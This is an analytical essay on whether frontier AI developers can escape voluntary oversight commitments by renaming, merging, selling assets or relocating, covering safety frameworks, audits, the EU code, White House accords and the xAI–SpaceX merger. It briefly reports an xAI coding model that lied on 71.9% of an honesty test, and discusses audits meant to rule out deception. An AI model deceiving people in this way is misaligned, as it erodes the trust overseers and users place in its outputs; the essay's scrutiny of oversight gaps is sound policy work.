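# Whether AI Developers Can Shed Oversight Commitments by Changing Name, Structure or Jurisdiction

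## What AI developers have promised, who is bound, and how the promises end

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made several public promises about safety. They have said that they will test new models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards where tests find such abilities, and let outsiders check the work. Such a promise is an oversight commitment, and the person or legal entity that makes it is the signatory. Most of these commitments are not legally binding, so a developer that regrets one can publicly withdraw it. It could also keep doing the same work under a new name, through a new company or from another country, and argue that the promise bound only the old organisation. Whether that argument succeeds depends first on what the commitment says about who made it, how long it lasts, and what happens when the company changes owner or structure.

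### Safety frameworks and third-party audits

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Most follow an if-then pattern. The developer names abilities that would worry it, such as real help in making a biological weapon, and says how it will test for them and what safeguards it will add before going further with a model that has them. In *Paris AI Summit*, a statement on the international summit of February 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claims to have published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The developer writes the policy, runs the tests and judges the results, and it can rewrite the policy later.

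In a third-party audit, someone other than the developer makes the assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition. The auditor verifies what a developer claims about safety and security, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to non-public information, which can include model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. A researcher who tests a public chatbot from outside may learn a good deal but isn't conducting an audit in this sense.

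Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company as a whole, including its software, computing hardware and governance, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, and because a clean result for one system is weak evidence about the firm that runs it. They also grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception. Current practice reaches the first level at most, and the top two are not yet feasible.

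An auditor who examines the whole organisation has a decent chance of noticing that a developer is moving staff and computers to a sister company, whereas one who tests a single model has almost none. But the auditor's mandate presumably stops at the organisation's boundary, which somebody has to define. Brundage and colleagues define a developer as an entity that trains frontier models or significantly extends their capabilities, so a new company doing that work would count as a developer too. It still wouldn't have to undergo an audit unless it had promised to or a law required it.

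*Frontier AI Auditing* is also a proposal, and some of its contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models and so have a stake in the idea. According to the paper, developers that now grant deep access usually do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and these developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. Outsiders therefore can't usually tell whether such a contract covers a change of owner.

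### Why most of the promises are voluntary

The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has no federal statute requiring them to submit a model for testing before release. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties, and several US states have begun to legislate. Where no binding law applies, oversight depends on what companies agree to.

Developers have reasons to agree to oversight. A 2026 Next Web report on government testing described cooperation partly as a way for companies to head off legislation. Brundage and colleagues add that a credible audit can reassure customers, investors and insurers. They also point out that audits take money and time, so if only some developers take part, the careful ones spend what their rivals save. Any signatory therefore has a continuing incentive to get out, though that isn't evidence that a particular company has tried.

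### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The first big collective promise came in 2023, when the Biden administration obtained commitments from 15 US companies. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight undertakings. Among other things, companies promise to conduct internal and external red-teaming (attacking their own systems to find faults), guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and publish reports on significant new models. Outsiders take part at the company's invitation, either as independent experts or by reporting flaws for a reward.

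In the document's only sentence on duration, the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The document doesn't specify whose regulations count or who decides when that condition is met. A company could argue that a state law is enough, while a critic could argue that only a federal law would be. The document has no clause on leaving early, on successors (entities that take over another's business) or on affiliates (entities under common control). It also doesn't name the companies; their names come from the government's announcements.

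The scope clause also limits commitments that mention particular models, applying them only to models more powerful than the current best model "produced by the company making the commitment". Suppose a signatory handed its frontier work to a sister company that has made no commitment and may have no earlier model to serve as the baseline. On a literal reading, the sister company's first model would fall outside the promise, however similar the staff and the code. A reading based on the document's purpose would probably include that model, and the document names no one to decide which reading applies.

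The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, when developers at a summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks. Ahead of the Paris summit the next year, Anthropic counted over 16 frontier companies that had committed to follow safety and security plans. It welcomed the pledges and also argued that governments should enforce the transparency of those plans, which suggests it doubted that voluntary promises were enough.

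### The European code and the American testing agreements

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is also voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with a binding law, the AI Act. A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission (2025) states in its FAQ on signing that the signatory should be someone with enough authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive. The code comes closer than any of the other collective promises to identifying a responsible legal entity.

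The public list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has 21 signatories under short names such as "Google" and "OpenAI", plus xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Readers can't tell from a short name which company in a corporate group made the promise, though the signed form may well identify it.

A signatory may withdraw from the code at any time, but its duties under the Act remain. The European Commission explains that a provider outside the code must show compliance by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission also invites signatories to sign each updated version, which suggests that a signature covers only the version signed. Neither the Commission's answers nor its list of signatories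 deals with mergers, successors or affiliates.

The nearest equivalent in the United States is a set of testing agreements with a small office inside NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026. The Next Web reported that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions of models with reduced safety guardrails. It also described the agreements as voluntary commitments rather than contracts, said companies can leave them at any time, and noted that the office has no power to block a release.

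In this case, the inspector changed its name when the Trump administration re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new emphasis on national security. The arrangement survived because both sides wanted it to, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to match the change.

In June 2026, Trump ordered a separate voluntary scheme for government review before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Officials met the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the government was not publishing the rules, which leaves outsiders unable to check whom they cover.

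### The evaluator pledges of September 2026

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its development of frontier AI, starting with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as one to give evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

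Both pledges were first made by individuals, but Anthropic has since adopted Amodei's as its own. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company writes that "we committed" to stronger outside assessment and links to his essay. It announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators.

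Accenture's role shows how much the pledge left open. Anthropic says an evaluator needs, among other things, to be independent of the company, including financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were still unsettled.

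OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House accord, and did not mention Altman's. Mowshowitz is a commentator and hopes the programme is only a first step, so his reading isn't proof of a retreat. Still, the gap affects who is bound, because when a chief executive makes a pledge in his own voice, the company can later point to a weaker promise of its own, and no document shows which of the two governs.

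### The White House accord

That other promise is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI.) It fits on one page, with a second for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

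- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed

Six executives signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The commitment is in the companies' name. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories at length, including their declaration that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law ever requires it. The promise should therefore outlast any one executive's time in the job. It is unclear whether "our companies" includes a parent, a subsidiary or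 a later buyer.

The accord is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". It also leaves the companies wide discretion because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

The promises also cover different companies. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, although Microsoft is on the European list and has a testing agreement with the US government. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not on the European list. A team that moved from one of these companies to another would come under a different set of promises, even if no company had withdrawn from any of them.

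The companies have since added dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that they had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is softer, with the companies saying they "will aim" to have the independent committee meet by 31 January, according to the statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). These dates are all for starting the work, and none is an end date for the promise.

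### The terms side by side

| Commitment | Who gave it | How long it lasts | How a signatory leaves | Successors and affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies, unnamed in the text; 15 at first, then Apple | Until regulations on substantially the same issues are in force (stated as an intention) | No term | No term |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies; over 16 by Anthropic's count | No term in Anthropic's account | No term in Anthropic's account | No term in Anthropic's account |
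| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Providers, through a person with authority to bind them; public list uses short names | No end date in the European Commission's answers; new signature invited for each update | Withdrawal at any time | No mention in the Commission's answers |
| US testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Five companies | None reported | At any time, according to The Next Web | None reported |
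| Evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Two chief executives; Anthropic later adopted its pledge as a company | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six executives, on behalf of "our companies" | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The last column matters most for a developer that changes its name or structure, and it has no positive entries. A promise can still survive such a change, but whether it does depends on general law if the promise has legal force, and otherwise on how the company and its counterparts choose to behave.

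One case has already tested the second possibility in a small way. According to the September reports, Musk signed the accord for xAI. In December, CNA listed SpaceX, his rocket company, among the companies at the White House meeting, while Folha de Pernambuco gave the name as "SpaceXSI". Neither report mentions any attempt to drop the promise. The White House treated the company as a signatory, and the company took on the same deadlines as the other five.

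## How relabelling differs from leaving or rewriting, and what it does to a commitment

A developer can withdraw a safety promise, rewrite it to be easier to meet, or carry on under a new identity. All three routes may lead to the same model with the same weak safeguards. The choice of route matters mainly because other people rely on the promise, and they learn much less about what has happened to it under some routes than under others.

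### Telling the routes apart

Two questions are usually enough to distinguish relabelling from leaving or rewriting a commitment. The first is whether largely the same people are still training the same line of models with the same code and computers. The second is whether customers, regulators and rivals still treat the developer as a company that has made the commitment.

Exit means that the organisation that gave a commitment openly withdraws from it. The developer usually continues the work, but it stops getting credit for the commitment because it has publicly withdrawn the promise. For example, a signatory exits the EU's code of practice when it uses its right to withdraw.

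A developer that amends a commitment continues its work and still claims credit for holding a commitment, but that credit now belongs to a different text. Anyone can compare the old version with the new one if the developer publishes both.

Relabelling means continuing substantially the same work under another name, entity or jurisdiction, so that the commitment no longer applies, or no longer clearly applies. Because its wording hasn't changed, the public may keep giving the developer credit for the commitment even though it has become doubtful that anyone is still bound by it. A developer would keep that credit by relabelling instead of leaving. If everyone saw at once that the commitment had lapsed, relabelling would have no advantage over leaving and would add legal fees.

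The definition of relabelling does not depend on motive. Companies rename themselves, merge and move for tax, funding and other routine reasons, and a commitment can stop applying as an unplanned side effect.

When a company changes only its name, its work continues and, ordinarily, so does the legal person that made the commitment. The commitment therefore still applies, and the change isn't relabelling in the sense used here. It could become relabelling if the company argued that the commitment applied only under the old name, and if the commitment's wording left room for that argument.

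A sale to an unrelated buyer is harder to classify. Suppose a developer sells its models, code and computers to a company that has made no such promise, and most of the staff go along. The same work continues, and whether the promise transfers to the buyer depends on the sale contract and general law. If the buyer announces that it doesn't accept the promise, the public stops giving it credit and the effect is close to exit, though the buyer isn't the company that made the promise. If the buyer keeps the old brand and safety page and says nothing, the sale may well have relabelled the work, even if the buyer paid full price and never considered the safety policy. If the buyer wanted only the customer list and closes the laboratory, no work remains for the promise to cover.

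Staff who leave to found a rival usually aren't relabelling their old company. That company still has the models and is still bound by its promise, and the public has no reason to attribute the promise to the new company until it makes one of its own. The founders take their experience with them, but a promise about how one company will run its training doesn't bind everyone who once worked there. If nearly everyone leaves and takes the technology too, the case is closer to relabelling, because the work itself has moved.

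Meta has replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Someone who searched for the old title might conclude that Meta had dropped its framework, but the new document describes itself as the second iteration and gives the former title in brackets, so it is an amendment. Without that parenthesis, the same text would look like a new policy. The old framework's opening section tied it to the safety commitments that Meta signed at Seoul in May 2024. The new section on scope doesn't mention Seoul, so readers have to work out for themselves that the document is connected to those commitments.

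### Amendment is the documented route

According to the public record, the leading developers have amended their commitments. Anthropic's case is the best documented because the company explained itself at length. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which readers took as a promise to pause if necessary.

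Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and split the old list in two. One part lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. The other lists recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone, including much stronger security for model weights.

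The main reason given in the policy is a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company pauses while others continue, the careless ones determine how fast the field moves and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added more specific difficulties. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for one firm, since a report by the research organisation RAND described the top standard of security as "currently not possible".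 Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Incentives were also a problem. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy, as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't believe this led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

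Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewrite changed somewhat less than the loss of the pause pledge suggests. The first version of the policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". A footnote in the second widened that exception, letting the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The pause was therefore always conditional in principle. Version 3.0 keeps the protections already in place but changes the starting point. The old policy started with strict safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if rivals didn't match them, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and adds stricter ones only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead.

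*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, though many people seem to have missed the footnote saying so. The post admits that it was easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. The public therefore thought the company had made a firmer promise than it had, without any change of name or structure.

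Still, anyone can follow what happened. Anthropic publishes each new version of the policy with a log of the differences and keeps earlier versions on its website, several with the changes marked. By July, the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed four revisions since version 3.0. The board also has to approve changes to the policy.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, a report card on nine AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Seven outside experts graded the companies, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered.

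The finding should be read with some caution. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes, the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. The finding also gives little detail on companies other than Anthropic, and that detail comes from one reviewer, who commented that OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust its requirements to what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid too. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, so the drift the finding describes began well before Anthropic's announcement.

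All four companies made these changes by rewriting their own documents under their own names, and the changes don't seem to have hurt their standing in the index much. Anthropic kept its overall grade of C+ and its first place. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and reviewers praised its threat modelling. Because the grades cover 37 indicators, they can't isolate the effect of weakening a pause pledge. But they suggest that a developer can openly weaken a central promise and keep much of its standing.

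Opinion among specialists was mixed. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary, concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Williams and Freund started out negative and became more favourable, partly because they think an honest change is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. But they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

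A developer can also leave its promise unchanged and fail to keep it, or read it very narrowly. Gallagher, whose article draws on tracking by the Midas Project, an advocacy group, describes a rule that xAI published in August 2025 against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Critics still knew which company had made the promise and could quote its text. After relabelling, they would first have to show that the promise still existed.

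### What relabelling does to the purposes of a commitment

Oversight commitments inform the public, reassure rivals, give auditors a continuous record and provide a basis for legal claims.

When a company openly changes its framework, the public can find out, as it did when Semafor and other outlets reported that Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge. Relabelling leaves the public with outdated information. The old page may stay online and describe a company that no longer does the work, while the new company has published nothing for a journalist to compare it with.

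A similar problem can arise with model names. In February 2026, Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that users had been running a new model under an old name. The inference could be wrong, and Google said it had carried out additional safety evaluations. But outsiders had to rely on the company to tell them whether the model had changed, and after a reorganisation they might have to rely on it in the same way to learn whether it still counts as the same developer.

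Relabelling may do the most damage to the reassurance that a commitment gives rivals. Anthropic hoped that its first policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies match one another's safeguards, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic's 2026 policy explicitly ties its commitments to what rivals do. In one scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to reduce overall risk at least as much as those competitors do, and to delay its own development and deployment until it can.

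Suppose one of the competitors moves its frontier work into a new company that publishes nothing about its safeguards. If Anthropic doesn't notice, it may hold back because of evidence about a company that no longer does the work. If it does notice, it no longer has strong evidence about every competitor, so the condition isn't met and Anthropic no longer has a duty to delay in that scenario. One developer's change of form could loosen other developers' promises too, since reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought that all the developers' frameworks excused strict application when competitors don't apply similar practices.

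Auditors have a different problem, because they need a continuous record. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own main procedures. Each of its risk reports must also discuss noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous report. Both checks compare a company with its own past, which a new entity doesn't have. Its first risk report has no earlier report to be compared with, and its auditor may have no right to see the old company's incident logs or staff complaints, even if the engineers are the same.

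*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability. Outsiders must be able to observe what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The paper compares six ways of governing AI and describes the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories as the weakest institutional design among them. Relabelling weakens these commitments further on all three parts of the test, because people need to know which organisation they are dealing with to observe it, question it or impose consequences on it.

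The last of the four jobs, grounding legal claims, matters where a law gives some force to a company's own promises. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. After an exit or an amendment, a regulator can still pursue the same company for what it did while the earlier promise stood. After relabelling, the regulator may first have to show that the new entity is bound by the old one's promises, and the old one may have no money, models or staff left. If the new entity is also a large frontier developer, the law applies to it too, but it can write its framework from scratch.

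The promise the public knows may differ from the one a regulator can enforce, even without relabelling. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. The Future of Life Institute describes it more generously, as a set of capability thresholds with required safety arguments. Anthropic is open about having two documents, and the company is the same under both, so this isn't relabelling. But people who admire the detailed voluntary policy may be crediting Anthropic with duties the state can't enforce.

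### How weakly anyone checked the promises of 2023

A lapsed promise is exposed only if somebody checks, and the historical evidence that anyone does isn't encouraging. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the conduct of the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

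The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13.3%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section gives that average as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements.

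A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company might have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. A high score doesn't always show that a company acted, either. Many companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they don't make models that produce them.

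The study does show how little outsiders could find out. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the commitments or to tell the public how companies were implementing them. About 17 months after the first companies signed, researchers working through hundreds of documents often couldn't tell whether well-known firms were doing what they had said they would. This would presumably have been even harder if the firms had been changing their names and structures.

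The study also shows that the scope clause that might let a new sister company's first model escape the commitments first appeared in September 2023. The July version covered models more powerful than the industry frontier, with GPT-4 and several others as examples of that frontier, so the baseline was the same whichever company in a group had trained a model.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate the incentives. Suppose public credit for a promise is worth 10 to a developer, in customers, recruits and goodwill with officials, and complying with the promise costs 14. If the developer exits openly, it loses the credit and another 8 in reputation. Relabelling costs 1, mostly in lawyers' fees, and the developer keeps the credit unless the public works out that the promise has lapsed while the same work goes on. This exposure has probability *q*, and if it happens, the developer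 loses the 10 of credit and 8 in reputation.

A developer that keeps the promise gets 10 in credit minus 14 for the burden of compliance, or −4. One that exits gives up the credit and avoids the burden, but the damage to its reputation leaves it at −8. So the developer keeps its promise despite disliking it, which is how reputation is supposed to sustain a voluntary commitment.

Relabelling undermines the arrangement. The developer starts with 10 − 1 = 9 and expects to lose 18*q*, so its expected result is 9 − 18*q*. This is better than the −4 from keeping the promise whenever *q* is below 13/18, or about 0.72. The developer would therefore relabel even if it thought exposure somewhat more likely than not.

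| Assumptions | Keep | Exit | Relabel | When relabelling is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −4 | −8 | 9 − 18*q* | *q* below about 0.72 |
| The duty follows the developer | −4 | −8 | −5 | Never |
| Exit costs no reputation, and exposure loses only the credit | −4 | 0 | 9 − 10*q* | *q* below 0.9 |

In the second row, the new entity has to comply just as the old one did, so relabelling yields 10 − 14 − 1 = −5. This is 1 worse than keeping the promise, because of the paperwork. The developer therefore has no incentive to relabel, even if detection doesn't improve.

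The third row shows that a developer can still gain from relabelling when leaving openly goes unpunished. In this case, exit carries no reputational penalty, and exposure removes only the credit. Exit now yields 0, which is better than keeping the promise, but relabelling yields 9 − 10*q*, which is better still whenever *q* is below 0.9. The developer no longer has a penalty to avoid, but it would still lose the credit by leaving openly.

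The table leaves out amendment, and adding it may help to explain why developers have preferred amendment to relabelling. Suppose keeping a rewritten promise reduces the developer's payoff by only 5, while the credit for it still adds 7. The net payoff is 2, which is better than relabelling under the original assumptions unless *q* is below about 0.39. These figures are invented, like the others. If they are roughly right, though, a rule that made amendment difficult without making the duty follow the developer could push some companies towards relabelling.

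An obvious objection is that a famous laboratory couldn't relabel itself unnoticed. There are only a few such laboratories, and reporters, investors and rivals watch them constantly. Their public records are also fuller. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. For a famous laboratory, *q* would be close to 1, and at 1 relabelling yields −9, which is worse than either keeping the promise or leaving openly.

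This is a good argument about whether people would notice the reorganisation, but *q* is the probability that they conclude the promise has lapsed, and they could follow a merger closely in the news without learning that. The company can say that it remains committed to safety or that it is reviewing its policies, and both statements may be true. Checking the 2023 White House commitments would not settle the matter, because they contain no term on successors. The White House went on treating SpaceX as a signatory to the 2026 accord after Musk had signed for xAI, but an official who cared less about the matter could have chosen not to pursue it. Many readers misjudged how firmly Anthropic's pause pledge bound the company even when its name and structure were unchanged and its policy was published, because the exception was in a footnote.

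## A new name or a merger: when the successor inherits the promise

Company law has settled rules about what happens to debts and contracts when a business changes its name or owner. Whether a successor inherits a promise depends on whether anyone could sue to enforce it. Suppose a developer has signed a contract giving an auditor three years of access to its models, and has also promised on its website to test every new model for dangerous abilities. The auditor could sue over the contract, but it is hard to see who could sue over the website promise.

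### What the law carries over

If the developer changes only its name, by amending its founding document, it remains the same legal person. It still owes the auditor three years of access, and the promise on its web page has whatever force it had before.

A statutory merger changes more than a company's name, because one of the companies stops existing. Delaware's rule is the best known, since so many large American companies are incorporated there. Under section 259 of its General Corporation Law, the absorbed company's "debts, liabilities and duties" attach to the survivor, and creditors can enforce them "to the same extent as if" the survivor had itself taken them on. The transfer is automatic, so the survivor owes the auditor access even if its managers have never heard of the contract, and the merging companies can't use their merger agreement to exclude the contract from the transfer.

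A company that buys another company's assets usually does not take on the seller's liabilities. It could buy the models, code, computers and brand, hire the staff, and leave the audit contract with the old company. The auditor would still have a valid right to inspect the old company, but that company would no longer be training models.

Courts recognise exceptions, and the California Supreme Court gave the traditional list in *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977). The buyer owes what the seller owed in four situations:

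- The buyer agreed, expressly or by implication, to take on the debt. Lawyers call this assumption.
- The sale amounts to a merger in everything but form, or a de facto merger. Typically the buyer pays in its own shares, so that the seller's owners become its owners, and the seller then closes down.
- The buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller.
- The parties arranged the sale fraudulently, to escape the seller's debts.

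The "mere continuation" test is narrower than its name suggests, as the facts of *Ray* show. A man fell from a defective ladder after the manufacturer had sold its business. The buyer was making the same ladders under the same name, with the same equipment, designs and staff, and customers saw no sign of a new owner. The court still found no mere continuation, because the buyer had paid an adequate price in cash and nobody was an officer, director or shareholder of both companies. A company that paid a fair price for an AI laboratory would probably not count as its continuation in law, even if it kept every engineer and every model.

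The court held that the ladder company could be liable anyway, under a new exception for successors that continue the same product line. It reasoned partly that a company that benefits from an established product's goodwill should also bear the cost of its defects. The objection to relabelling rests on a similar intuition. But the exception covers injuries from defective products, and most states have declined to adopt it.

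### Why an unenforceable promise doesn't transfer

All these rules determine who owes an existing legal obligation. Delaware's statute makes the survivor liable "to the same extent", so if nobody could have sued the old company over a promise on its web page, nobody can sue the survivor over it either.

Whether the developer merges or sells its assets therefore matters a great deal for the audit contract, but not for the voluntary safety pledge on its web page. The fraud exception doesn't help enforce the pledge, because it protects creditors, and a sale designed purely to escape a voluntary pledge doesn't cheat anyone the seller legally owed.

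But some promises have more legal force than they seem to. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, wrote to both companies that WhatsApp had to keep its privacy promises after the sale. Breaking them could be a deceptive practice, even though they went further than Facebook's own. However, WhatsApp's users had handed over personal data because of those promises, and it is harder to name a consumer who gave something up because a laboratory promised to test whether its models could help someone make bioweapons.

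A successor can also adopt the promise itself. If it leaves the old safety page online and tells customers that it follows the policy, it is making a new claim and may be liable if that claim is false. The same applies to a framework it publishes under a law such as California's SB 53. In both cases, the successor is liable for its own conduct, so nobody has to prove that it inherited the promise.

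### How xAI became SpaceXAI

xAI has been through both a merger and a change of name, five months apart. Musk announced on 2 February 2026 that SpaceX had acquired it. Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, reported his explanation, which was that AI needs more power and cooling than data centres on Earth can supply, so the combined company would launch data centres into orbit.

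SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), dated 31 January, set out two mergers under Nevada law. First, a shell company owned by SpaceX would merge into X.AI Holdings Corp., the xAI group's parent company, which would survive as a SpaceX subsidiary. Immediately afterwards, X.AI Holdings Corp. would merge into a second shell and cease to exist separately. The second shell would survive under the name X.AI Holdings LLC. According to the agreement, the two mergers were to be treated as a single transaction because the parties wanted them to qualify as a reorganisation under federal tax law.

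Nevada's merger statute has the same basic effect as Delaware's, and the agreement refers to Nevada law for the consequences of both mergers. X.AI Holdings LLC therefore owes whatever X.AI Holdings Corp. owed. The merger alone doesn't make SpaceX owe it too, since SpaceX didn't merge with anything and only owns the surviving company. If a company lower down in the xAI group had made a promise, the mergers didn't affect that promise, because they changed only who owned the company.

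No heading in the agreement's table of contents mentions safety policies or public commitments, which is normal because merger agreements are mostly about shares. One heading refers to "No Third-Party Beneficiary", the usual label for a clause that stops outsiders from enforcing a contract. An evaluator or a government presumably couldn't have used the agreement to enforce xAI's safety promises.

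In May, Musk seemed to announce the end of the surviving company as well. Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) quoted him as saying xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company, so it will just be SpaceXAI". Unlike a company that merges into another, one that legally dissolves pays or provides for its debts and passes what is left to its owners. If X.AI Holdings LLC dissolved and SpaceX took over its models, creditors would have a decent argument that SpaceX was continuing the same business under the same ownership. People relying on a voluntary safety promise would have no debt on which to base that argument.

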